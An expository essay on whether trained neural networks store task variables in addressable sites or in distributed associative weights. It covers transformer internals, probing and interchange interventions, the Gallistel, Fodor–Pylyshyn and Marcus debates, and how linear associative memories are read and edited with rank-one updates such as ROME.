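# Where trained neural networks store task variables: addressable memory or distributed weights

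## Addressable memory, associative weights and how researchers look inside a network

A conventional computer stores each item of data at a numbered location in memory, called its address. A program can read or overwrite the item at that address without touching anything else. An artificial neural network consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network turns inputs into the desired outputs. Nobody assigns a place in the network to any particular piece of information. Yet many tasks seem to require a network to keep pieces of information separate, such as the value of a variable in a computer program, the owner of an object in a story, or the position of a target in a maze. A central question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks, is where a network holds such information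 and whether anyone can find and change it there.

The small task "x = 5, y = x, what is y?" shows the contrast. A register machine, the textbook model of a computer with a row of numbered cells and a list of instructions, writes 5 into the cell reserved for x, copies that value into the cell reserved for y, and reads out y's cell. If x were 8 instead, the same copying and reading would return 8.

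Some networks learn only to link cues to answers. In training, such a network receives each question as a pattern of numbers, together with the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, until every question pattern produces its answer pattern. With 26 letters and ten digits there are 6,500 questions of this form, and one set of weights has to store the answers to all of them. No cell in the network contains x. Each answer depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other answers. This storage is called associative because the weights return an output when given a cue, and many associations share the same weights.

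A *task variable* is a quantity that a task requires the system to hold and use, such as the value of x. *Variable binding* links a variable, or a role, to its current value so that the system can fetch the value later. *Dereferencing* means following a name or pointer to the value it stands for, as in going from y to x and from x to 5. An *objective* is what the system's behaviour tends towards across inputs, as distinct from its current target. In the example, the objective is to output the value of whichever variable the question names, and it stays the same when the 5 becomes an 8. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, point out that binding variables through addresses lets classical computers keep the machinery separate from the values, so one procedure works for any input. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether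 computation needs addresses at all.

### Three tests of addressable storage

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026), a study of small networks trained on artificial facts, defines addressability in a way that works for both networks and computers. A stored fact is addressable if it occupies an identifiable site, an editor can write to that site alone, and the computation rereads the site when it uses the fact.

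The cells of a register machine pass the first two tests easily. Associative weights do less well on isolation. One could call the whole set of weights the site of "x = 5, y = x", but any change large enough to alter that answer is likely to disturb other answers.

Rereading is the least obvious requirement, and even a register machine can fail it. Suppose the machine has copied 5 from x's cell to y's cell, and someone then writes 7 into x's cell. The site was identifiable and the write changed nothing else, but the answer to "what is y?" is still 5, because the machine doesn't read x's cell again. If y's cell had held a pointer to x instead of a copy of the number, the answer would have changed to 7. So an editor who wants a correction to reach everything that depends on a value needs to know where the value is stored and whether later steps reread that location.

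Niu calls a memory fine-grained to the extent that each fact has its own site. When several facts share a site, editing one can change the others.

### Addressing by location and by content

A register machine finds x by its location, such as cell 12, regardless of what that cell contains. A system can instead search by content. It supplies part of an item, or something close to it, and gets back the stored item that matches best.

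*Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a network coupled to a separate memory, which it addresses by both content and location. The paper explains that content addressing alone is awkward for variables because a procedure for multiplying x by y has to work for any two numbers, so the numbers cannot serve as the cue for finding them. In principle, content addressing can do everything that location addressing does, because a stored item could include its own location. In the experiments, though, built-in location addressing proved essential for some forms of generalisation.

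Storing a label beside each value removes much of the difficulty. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) contrast this arrangement with classical models of human memory, in which retrieval depends on how similar a cue is to the stored pattern itself. Key-value memory uses one representation to find an item (the key) and another for what comes back (the value), so a system can make its keys easy to tell apart while still storing its values accurately. With x and y as keys, both variables can hold 5 without being confused.

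A system can find items by content whether or not each item has its own place. Some network routers contain memory chips that search by content, but each entry has its own row, which an engineer can overwrite without changing the others. Associative weights also respond to a content cue but have no rows, so unlike the chips, they generally fail the isolation test.

### The parts of a transformer

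Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, known as the residual stream. The vector begins as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then reads from it and adds something to it. If h stands for the residual stream before a layer, the two halves of the layer update it as follows, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with a rescaling step left out:

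h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, the stream can work as a kind of memory. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that different layers can use different subspaces, or sets of directions within the vector. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering. What a layer writes stays in its subspace until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information by reading it and writing out its negative.

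Attention (Attn in the formula) moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores each position it can read from by computing q · k / √d, where q is the query at the current position, k is the key at the position being scored, and d is the number of dimensions the head uses. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that sum to one. The head uses these proportions as weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In standard language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

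In the opening task, an early head could copy the name x into the stream at the position of the 5. At the later x, in "y = x", another head would form a query for that name, match it to the key at the position of the 5, and copy the number to the later x. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports essentially this arrangement in a small transformer trained to add variables. After the first layer, the positions of the constants carried their variables' names in transformed form, and the second layer matched name with name. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe such a step in programming terms, where the query carries a pointer, the key carries an address, and the value carries a payload. Attention is thus a form of key-value memory that finds entries by similarity rather than by cell number.

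The feed-forward layer (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector h, often to about four times its width, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and W₂ returns the result to the original size. Barez and colleagues write that, roughly, attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge.

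### Weights and activations

A running transformer contains weights and activations. The weights are the entries of its matrices, which stay fixed after training. The activations are the vectors that the network recomputes for each input, including the residual streams, queries, keys and values. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the weights to a program's compiled code and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. In this analogy, a program variable corresponds to a neuron or to a direction in the space of activations. Often it has to be a direction, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

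Where a network stores an item therefore depends on the item. The 5 in "x = 5" exists only in the activations and is gone when the next input arrives. The general procedure for looking up a name is in the weights. A fact such as the capital of France is always in the weights, but it appears in the activations only when a prompt requires it. An objective could be in either place, because a user's instruction is part of the input, whereas a tendency acquired in training is in the weights.

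The three tests therefore mean different things in the two cases. A site for the 5 is some combination of layer, position and subspace, and a write to it lasts for a single run. The capital of France is stored in the weights, so its site is a set of weights and a write affects every later input. Evidence that a network has addressable variables in its activations does not show whether the facts in its weights are also addressable.

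### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. For the opening task, a researcher would generate several thousand programs in which x takes values from 0 to 9, run the network on them, and record the residual stream at one layer and one position. The researcher would then train a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the true value of x from each recorded vector, and measure its accuracy on new programs. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so if the probe scores 95%, the value of x is decodable at that layer and position.

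Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this does not show that the network uses the variable. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the variable. The opening task has this flaw because x, y and the correct answer always have the same value. A probe for one is therefore a probe for all three, and only programs with additional variables could separate them. Finally, a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the variable on its own or fit noise.

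Hewitt and Liang introduced a standard check for that last problem in 2019. The researcher assigns labels at random, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. A large difference suggests that the activations contain the variable, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Interchange interventions

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the output. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, does this with two inputs, such as the base "x = 5, y = x, what is y?" and the source "x = 7, y = x, what is y?" The researcher runs the network on the source and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, then runs it on the base, replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers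 finish. If the answer changes from 5 to 7, the replaced vector carried the value and later computation depended on it. Repeating the swap across layers and positions traces the number's path from the first assignment to the answer.

The success rate is the share of such pairs in which the swap changes the network's top answer to the expected one. If researchers have a candidate algorithm for the task, they make the matching change to a variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network and the algorithm then agree.

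A swap can also cover only part of a vector. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs of assignments like those in the opening task. They suspected that the 512-number residual stream kept numbers and variable names in separate subspaces. Using simple classifiers, they found 10 components that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only those components between programs succeeded 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names. Probing is useful here because it identifies a candidate site that an intervention can then test.

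An interchange intervention is like a temporary write to addressable memory. If swapping the value of x succeeds, that is evidence that x has an identifiable site and that later computation reads it. To test isolation, the researcher must also query another variable after the swap and check that the answer has not changed.

With well-chosen inputs, the method can distinguish a pointer from a value. For example, the base program could be "x = 5, z = 3, y = x, what is y?", whose answer is 5, and the source program "x = 7, z = 8, y = z, what is y?", whose answer is 8. Swapping in a vector from the source that holds the fetched value should change the base program's answer from 5 to 8. Swapping in a vector that holds only a pointer to z should change it to 3, because the network will look up z in the base program. Neither program produces 3 on its own, so the result is hard to explain as simple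 copying of an answer. Prakash and colleagues found this pattern in a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories instead of programs.

### When decoding and intervention disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to an image transformer that they had trained to count shapes. The network has a summary token, whose final state determines the predicted count. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the token changed the prediction only in the last layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained shapes, yet swapping those patches could flip the prediction, so a probe's failure at a site does not prove that the site has no effect on the prediction. In the last layers, probes could read the count from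 these patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect.

One cause of such mismatches is how researchers fit their probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, then swapped the component of the activations along the probe's direction between people born in different decades. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Swaps along its direction, however, brought the model's answers no closer to the intended decade than no intervention did, with a squared error of 13.7 in both cases. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, fitted less well (0.25) but cut the intervention error to 7.1. A direction trained directly on the outcomes of interventions lowered it to 6.4.

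Along each principal direction of the activations, least squares sets the probe's weight to the activations' covariance with the target divided by their variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is close to zero, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a very large weight. The ridge penalty limits this by adding a constant to the divisor. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 people, so some of the good fit may be overfitting. But the failure also appeared in a toy transformer for which they could enumerate every possible input up to length eight, so sampling error can't explain it there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result, in which altering some of the features a probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

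Interventions are more trustworthy than probes for showing whether a network uses a variable, but they have limits too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes the output under the tested conditions, but does not show that the site is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold on new kinds of input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews ways a swap can mislead. Swapping a subspace can succeed by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, though researchers disagree about how common this is. If the mapping between network and algorithm is flexible enough, any network can appear to implement any algorithm. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because later layers sometimes correct for the change or use a second copy of the variable.

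Success rates are also averages. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy does not show which inputs produce the failures. A score of 90% could come from a network that fails on a random tenth of programs, or from one that handles every program correctly except those with the answer on the first line, where it uses some other method.

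## The argument that computation needs addressable symbols, and the replies

Experiments can show whether a particular network has addressable variables, but whether a system could do without them is an older dispute, much of it about animals. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and A. P. King argued that even ants and bees perform calculations that require a memory with separate operations for reading and writing. Neuroscientists usually locate memory in the synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths change with experience. Gallistel and King doubted that synapses could provide such a memory and proposed molecules inside the neurons, such as RNA, instead. Artificial networks also store what they learn in connection strengths, so much of the argument, if it is sound, applies to them too.

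### Facts, associations and readable weights

In *Learning and Representation*, Gallistel (2017) distinguishes signals, which carry information from place to place, from symbols, which carry it forward in time. In a computer, the signals are pulses of current and the symbols are bit patterns in a register. In an animal, nerve impulses don't last, so something else has to preserve the information they carried in a form that later computations can use.

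Nobody can know in advance what those computations will be. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) gives the example of a parent whose spouse asks whether they can collect the dry cleaning on the way to pick up the children. The answer depends on how long the remaining tasks at work usually take, the extra distance, the traffic at that hour, the time needed to park and the penalty for being late. The parent learned each of these on a different occasion, without anticipating this question.

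Bees provide a simpler case. A returning forager's dance indicates the angle between the food and the sun. Suppose the food lies at a compass bearing of 150 degrees and the sun is at 120. The dance then indicates 30 degrees to the right of the sun. If an experimenter closes the hive until the sun has moved to 180 degrees, a bee that had stored only the response "fly 30 degrees to the right of the sun" would miss the food by 60 degrees. Bees actually fly 30 degrees to the left of the sun, toward the food. Gallistel points out that they must have combined what they learned from the dance with what they know about the sun's daily path.

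Gallistel thinks an association cannot support such uses because it doesn't state a fact. As an example of a fact stored in the brain, a neuroscientist had offered a link between two people, JA and BP, which recordings had revealed in a patient. Gallistel replies that someone who knows only that JA and BP are associated can't tell whether they are neighbouring towns, a solvent and what it dissolves, or joint owners of a carwash. The statement "JA is the former wife of BP" does imply that JA is neither a town nor a solvent.

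This argument is weaker against a network whose cue can include the relation than against a bare link between two items. If a set of weights returns BP for "JA, former husband" and someone else for "JA, father", a later step can draw inferences from those answers.

Gallistel also argues that a network could not read a fact from a weight even if the weight recorded one. A connection multiplies the incoming signal by its weight, and the receiving neuron gets only the product. If the neuron receives 12, the weight could be 3 and the signal 4, or the weight 2 and the signal 6. In a network with more connections than inputs and outputs combined, someone who knew every input and output still could not work out the weights. In traditional theories, the strength of an association also depends on how often two things occurred together, how close in time they were, and how intense they were, so it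 cannot represent any one of these.

The weight can be recovered from the product when the signal is known. If the rest of the network always sends a 1, for example, the product equals the weight. A network that supplies a known cue needs only the answer the weights jointly produce, not the individual weights. Gallistel accepts that a neuron with independent access to the signal could estimate the weight, and that a suitable architecture might store numbers in binary code across banks of two-state synapses. He objects that nothing known about the nervous system provides the read and write operations these banks would need. That is a claim about anatomy, so it doesn't settle what a network could do in principle.

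### Dead reckoning in the desert ant

*Cataglyphis* ants forage on a salt pan in Tunisia, on journeys that can cover more than 1,200 metres and last over an hour. When they find food, they set a course for the nest by dead reckoning, which means adding up every displacement since leaving home. They measure distance by counting their steps and take their direction from the sun, corrected for the time of day.

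With the nest at (0, 0), let P be the ant's stored position in metres east and north. A step of length s in direction θ, measured clockwise from north, changes it as follows:

P_new = P_old + (s sin θ, s cos θ)

Suppose an ant walks 50 metres east, 40 metres north and 20 metres west, and then finds food. The stored sum goes from (50, 0) to (50, 40) to (30, 40). The ant has walked 110 metres but is only 50 metres from the nest, since √(30² + 40²) = 50. To get home, it reverses both signs to get (−30, −40), a straight run of 50 metres about 37 degrees west of south.

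According to Gallistel, the ant also copies (30, 40) to another memory location, along with the smell of the food, so that it can return to the food later. This copy has to stay at (30, 40) while the running sum changes with every step and returns to (0, 0) at the nest.

The running sum must not leak either. If it shrank by 1% a minute, an ant that rested beside the food for ten minutes would end up with about (27, 36) and stop nearly five metres short of the nest. In Gallistel's description, its brain would represent it as getting closer to home while it sat still. A leak on the outward journey would also spoil the direction, because the early displacements would have shrunk more than the later ones. Gallistel takes the ant's pace to be a millimetre, so a kilometre requires about a million additions, each of which has to leave the memory in a state distinguishable from the one before.

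Neuroscientists have built network models of dead reckoning that store position as a self-sustaining bump of activity that moves through a population of neurons. Gallistel objects that neurons that keep firing use energy for as long as the memory lasts, and that a tiny volume of tissue can neither supply that much energy nor get rid of the heat. Artificial networks don't have this problem. A single linear unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 adds up its inputs without loss, while with a weight of 0.99 it loses 1% of the stored total at every step.

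In a reply to Gallistel and King's book, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that dead reckoning and many other abilities need a memory that the brain can write to and read from, but he sees no reason why a neural network can't have one. Gallistel and King concede that either self-sustaining activity or connection strengths could provide such a memory. Piccinini adds that digital computers are one very specialised kind of neural network.

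Two units, A and B, can store one bit if each is an input to the other and fires only when none of its inputs is active. While A fires, it keeps B silent, and B's silence lets A keep firing. A brief signal from outside can silence A, which releases B, and the pair stays in the new state after the signal ends. Rows of such pairs form a register, and further units can select which register to read or overwrite. An engineer can therefore design a network that contains addressable memory, but this example does not show whether evolution or training would produce one.

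### Lookup tables and pointers

Western scrub jays bury food in more than 30,000 places and retrieve it weeks or months later. If a jay can set a course from any cache to any other, it can face about 900 million journeys. (Gallistel puts the number at around ten billion, which is too high, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Each course is the destination's coordinates minus the starting point's, so to fly from (30, 40) to (−10, 60), the bird has to travel (−40, 20). No brain could have a separate inborn circuit for every pair of caches.

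Gallistel objects that many network models of dead reckoning combine numbers by looking up the result in a table. They have neurons for every combination of values, and a separate table for every pair of variables. If each variable can take 100 values, a table for two variables needs 10,000 entries, a table for three needs a million, and a table for k variables needs 100^k. Long addition avoids this growth. A child who memorizes the sum of any two digits, with or without a carry, needs only 200 cases to add numbers of any length column by column. But the child has to store the digits and the carry between steps, so this method also requires memory.

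Networks don't have to use tables, however. A single unit with a weight of +1 on one input and −1 on the other subtracts any number from any other. Two of these units, one for each coordinate, could compute every course the jay needs. But they can't select the right two positions out of 30,000 and bring them to the inputs. The hard part of the jay's problem is therefore retrieval, and the dispute is about what kind of retrieval is good enough.

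In their 2021 conference poster *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, Nagle, Stevensen and Ball argue that associative retrieval is enough. They modelled how jays choose between trays in which they have buried food. The model's memory is a single grid of weights that links the features of a tray to the value of the food in it, with all the links stored on top of one another. The model chose appropriate caches. Such a grid recalls unrelated patterns perfectly but blends similar ones, which Nagle and colleagues regard as useful because real cues are imprecise. They think a memory that has to keep every symbol separate would waste energy.

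But choosing a tray by its features only requires matching a cue to a value, which is what associative memory does best. The birds have to do more in the experiments that Gallistel relies on. Jays remember what they buried in each place, when, and which other jay was watching. They prefer fresh mealworms to peanuts, but go to the peanuts first once the worms have had time to rot. They also avoid a food they have already buried if they later learn that it perishes.

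An associative memory could handle a simple version of that last case. If "worm" is one of the features in the cue, lowering the value linked to it lowers the value of every tray of worms. But the right choice also depends on the age of each cache. The bird has to retrieve the burial time, subtract it from the present time and compare the result with the time worms take to rot. Nagle and colleagues were still extending their model to beliefs that change after burial. Their result shows that some of the jay's behaviour needs no addresses, but it doesn't yet cover the behaviour that Gallistel's argument mainly relies on.

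A conventional computer would retrieve the numbers by indirect addressing, in which one address leads to another. In Gallistel's view, this is what separates a variable from its value. Suppose cell 12 stands for the variable "distance to the food" and contains the number 47, and cell 47 contains the distance, 10 metres. If the food moves to 25 metres away, the program writes 25 into cell 47. If the animal switches to a different food source, whose distance is in cell 48, the program writes 48 into cell 12. The instructions that use the distance refer only to cell 12, so they stay the same in both cases, and the same routine works for any number of food sources. A cell can also point to a cell that points to another, which makes lists and trees possible.

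Gallistel finds a precedent in the genome. A stretch of DNA called a promoter works as a gene's address, and some genes produce proteins that bind to the promoters of other genes. Activating one "eye" gene in this way leads to the growth of an entire eye, although the gene's own protein isn't part of the eye's structure. This shows that cells contain machinery for indirect addressing, but not that animals use anything like it to store what they learn.

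Addresses also don't have to be numbered locations. Gershman and colleagues treat the keys of a key-value memory as addresses. In their account, each key is a pattern of neural activity, and strengthening synapses between neurons that fire together could link it to its content. They propose that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex the values. In food-caching birds, researchers have found a distinct pattern of hippocampal activity for each of more than 100 caches, even where several were in the same place, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food. In people, the evidence includes the feeling of knowing an answer that won't come to mind, which could arise when the brain finds the key but fails to retrieve the value. In one experiment, people could report whether they knew the answer to a trivia question faster than they could give it. Gershman and colleagues describe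 these connections as speculative.

This kind of memory can follow pointers if the value from one lookup can serve as the query for the next. It would then have the main advantage of indirect addressing without numbered cells or special molecules, if the keys differ enough for a query to pick out the right one.

### Systematic thought and rules over variables

Philosophers and psychologists had made a similar argument from language. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections. They pointed out that any speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected to find systematicity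 in animals too. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Their explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved" has no such parts. In the network, these two units are as unrelated to each other as either is to a unit for "has a handle".

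Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that adding memory units to a connectionist network changes its connections, and therefore its computation, whereas a Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program. This objection largely doesn't apply to transformers, because a longer input gives the model more positions to read from without changing its weights, although the length it can handle is limited.

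At about the same time, Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed how a network could build a sentence from reusable parts. Each role, such as the one who loves, and each filler, such as John, has its own pattern of activity. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying their patterns, then adds the bindings together on the same units. John's pattern is therefore the same in both sentences, and only its role differs. Given a role, the network can recover the filler exactly if the role patterns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

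Smolensky also considered networks that reserve a separate pool of units for each role, and described the pools as "essentially registers". These work perfectly until every pool is full, and then the network can hold nothing more. Overlapping role patterns have no such sharp limit, but the bindings become harder to tell apart as their number grows. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* presents the method in general form, with separate units for each item as a special case, so registers and fully distributed storage are two ends of one range.

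Someone editing a network can replace the filler of one role without changing the others, as long as the role patterns are independent. A variable can therefore be addressable even though all the bindings occupy the same units.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, cited such efforts to represent structure in networks and concluded that the two sides could not really be disagreeing about structure. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had never denied that a network could carry structured symbols, and they noted that leading connectionists agreed one could build a Turing machine out of simple threshold units. They claimed that such a network would merely implement the classical architecture. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes this as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative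 to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Many researchers proposed models meant to escape this dilemma, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they did.

If neural networks merely implemented a symbolic system, connectionism would fail as a theory of the mind. But this would be the best outcome for a researcher looking for variables in a trained network, because there would be something definite to find.

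In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus recast the dispute as one about variables and argued that neural systems could be organised to manipulate symbols. His argument focused on rules that apply to every instance in a domain and give different inputs different outputs. The simplest is the identity rule, whose output is the same as its input.

In a task that Marcus introduced in 1998, people see binary numbers paired with copies of them. All the examples are even, so the last digit is always 0. When people then see an odd number, such as 1111, they typically copy it without difficulty, according to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021). A simple network with one input and one output unit per digit tends to answer 1110. Its last output was 0 in every example, and because its last input was also always 0, training never adjusted the weights from that input.

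The network could represent the rule, since a weight of 1 from each input to the matching output, and 0 everywhere else, copies odd and even numbers alike. But many other sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, and nothing in the training favours this one. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* attributes the failure to a missing bias towards matching each input with the corresponding output. To a person, the fourth digit of the input obviously corresponds to the fourth digit of the output. These networks learn general associations between inputs and outputs, and many of their applications, such as recognising a digit from pixels, involve no copying.

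Whether a network can apply a rule to new symbols also depends on how it encodes its inputs. Suppose that AA and BB are valid words and AB is not. A person will guess that YY is valid and YZ is not, even without having seen Y or Z before. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that a broad class of learning methods, including deep feed-forward networks trained in the standard way, cannot make this inference under some common encodings. One of these gives each letter its own unit, so training provides no information about the units for Y and Z. When letters share units, the network can partly generalise to new letters. Marcus's concern about networks that learn only associations was therefore justified for an important class of cases, but not for every encoding and architecture.

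### Brains and trained networks

Gallistel's argument makes one claim about brains and another about neural networks in general, and the evidence for the two is quite different. The claim about brains is that they have an addressable memory made of molecules. This is appealing partly because such a memory would use little energy. Gallistel estimates that storing the ant's position in RNA-like strings during an hour's run would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy, whereas a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million. It is less clear that the memory would be fast enough. On Gallistel's figures, a string long enough to hold one coordinate takes about a fifth of a second to build, and an ant that covers a kilometre in an hour takes more than fifty steps in that fifth of a second. The cell would have to add several steps at once or build many strings in parallel.

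Three laboratories published results in 2014 and 2015 that Gallistel counts as support. In sea slugs and mice, learned responses survived after researchers erased the synaptic changes that supposedly stored them, and in ferrets, individual cells of the cerebellum seemed to time and remember an interval. *Revisiting Gallistel's conjecture* (2016), a sympathetic account, interprets such findings to mean that memories are inside the cells and that synapses give efficient access to them, but it admits that nobody yet has a theory of the mechanism. The return of a memory can also be explained without a molecular code. Gershman and colleagues review many cases in which animals recovered from experimentally induced amnesia, and conclude that the stored content had survived but retrieval had failed.

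Gallistel (2017), in *The Coding Question*, argues that researchers can draw conclusions about the brain's code before they know what it is made of, just as biologists accepted genes long before they knew the structure of DNA. Piccinini thinks the comparison fails because no instrument could then reveal the structure of genes, while scientists have studied the nervous system in detail for a century, and adds that researchers tested molecular theories of memory around the 1950s and eventually gave them up for lack of evidence. So far the molecular proposal has more support from arguments about efficiency than from experiments.

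According to Gallistel, neural networks, unlike conventional computers, have no symbolic memory. His example is an attractor network, which recognises an image by settling into the stored state that most resembles it. The network can't be in two states at once, so it can't represent one match as twice as likely as another, and it can't easily combine visual evidence with an estimate of its own location. This is a fair criticism of attractor networks but not of transformers, which score every position they can read from and turn the scores into proportions.

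Piccinini's point shows that a network can contain addressable memory, and Marcus's task shows that training does not always produce the general rule. The remaining question is which networks acquire variables when variables help with a task. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on short programs did acquire them, although its design included no registers.

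## How one weight matrix stores and returns many associations

A network without registers can keep many associations in a single matrix of weights, and several researchers worked out how in 1972. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) describes a sending and a receiving group of neurons, in which each connection between the groups changes in proportion to the activity at both its ends. When the sending group repeats one pattern of a stored pair, the receiving group produces the other, plus some noise from the other pairs. Anderson called this an interactive memory because the stored items affect one another. The same arithmetic describes facts that training leaves in the weights and variables that a network binds during a run, which are the two kinds of memory in the dispute over addresses.

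### Storing and reading

Each stored item consists of two vectors, a key k and a value v. Their outer product, written v kᵀ, is a grid of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. The memory M is the sum of these grids:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To read from the memory, the network multiplies M by a query q:

Mq = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … + (kₙ · q) vₙ

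The result is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Suppose the query is k₁. If k₁ has length 1 and all the other keys are at right angles to it, the other terms are zero and the memory returns exactly v₁. If some of the other keys are not at right angles to k₁, their values leak into the result, which is called interference or cross-talk.

Suppose a memory holds x = 5 and y = 3. The key for x is (1, 0) and the key for y is (0.6, 0.8). The code for 5 is (1, 0) and the code for 3 is (0, 1). The outer product for x has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the one for y has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum, M, has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Querying M with x's key returns (1, 0.6). The 1 comes from the code for 5, and the 0.6 is interference from y, equal to the overlap between the two keys. Querying with y's key returns (0.6, 1).

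The network can still recover the right number by taking the dot product of the result with the code for each possible answer and selecting the answer with the highest value. For x, the dot product is 1 with the code for 5 and 0.6 with the code for 3, so the network outputs 5. A language model selects its most likely next token in the same way.

A better query can also remove the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) has an overlap of 1 with x's key and 0 with y's key, so multiplying M by it returns exactly (1, 0). Such a query exists for every item as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, which is Smolensky's condition for recovering a filler exactly from its role. But constructing the query for one item requires taking all the other keys into account.

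### Overwriting one association

Now suppose x changes to 8, whose code is (−1, 0). A standard way to overwrite the old value is to calculate how far the memory's current answer is from the new one and add a correction along x's key:

M_new = M + (v − Mk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This is called a rank-one update because the correction is a single outer product. The current answer for x is (1, 0.6), so the difference is (−2, −0.6), and the new matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Querying x now returns (−1, 0), the code for 8. But querying y now returns (−0.6, 0.64) instead of (0.6, 1), a change of 0.6 times the difference, because the keys overlap by 0.6.

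The network still returns 3 for y, but by a much smaller margin. Before the change, 3 scored 1 and the next-highest value scored 0.6. Now 3 scores 0.64 and 8 scores 0.6. If the query is slightly off, say (0.65, 0.76) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the network returns 8. Before the change, it would have returned 3 for the same query by a wide margin. A test that queried y only with its exact key would not detect this damage.

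ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, uses this formula. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that ROME's update is exact for the edited fact but has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts in the same matrix.

In the example, the correction can leave the output for y unchanged if it uses (1, −0.75) in place of x's key. The new matrix then has the rows (−1, 1.5) and (0, 1.25). It returns (−1, 0) for x and still returns (0.6, 1) for y. This correction changes the weights 1.25 times as much as one that uses x's key. If the keys overlapped by 0.99, it would change them about 7 times as much.

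This protection fails once there are more keys than dimensions. Add a variable z with the key (0, 1). The key for x is now a combination of the other two: subtract 0.8 times z's key from y's key and divide by 0.6. Since reading is linear, the same relation holds between the three answers, so no change to the matrix can alter the answer for x while leaving those for y and z unchanged. An editor can only choose how to distribute the errors. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this choice as a least-squares problem, with one coefficient for errors on the new associations and another for errors on the old ones. Making the coefficient for the new associations very large makes them exact and disturbs the old ones as little as possible within that limit. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, works this way. Making the coefficient for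 the old associations very large gives priority to protecting them.

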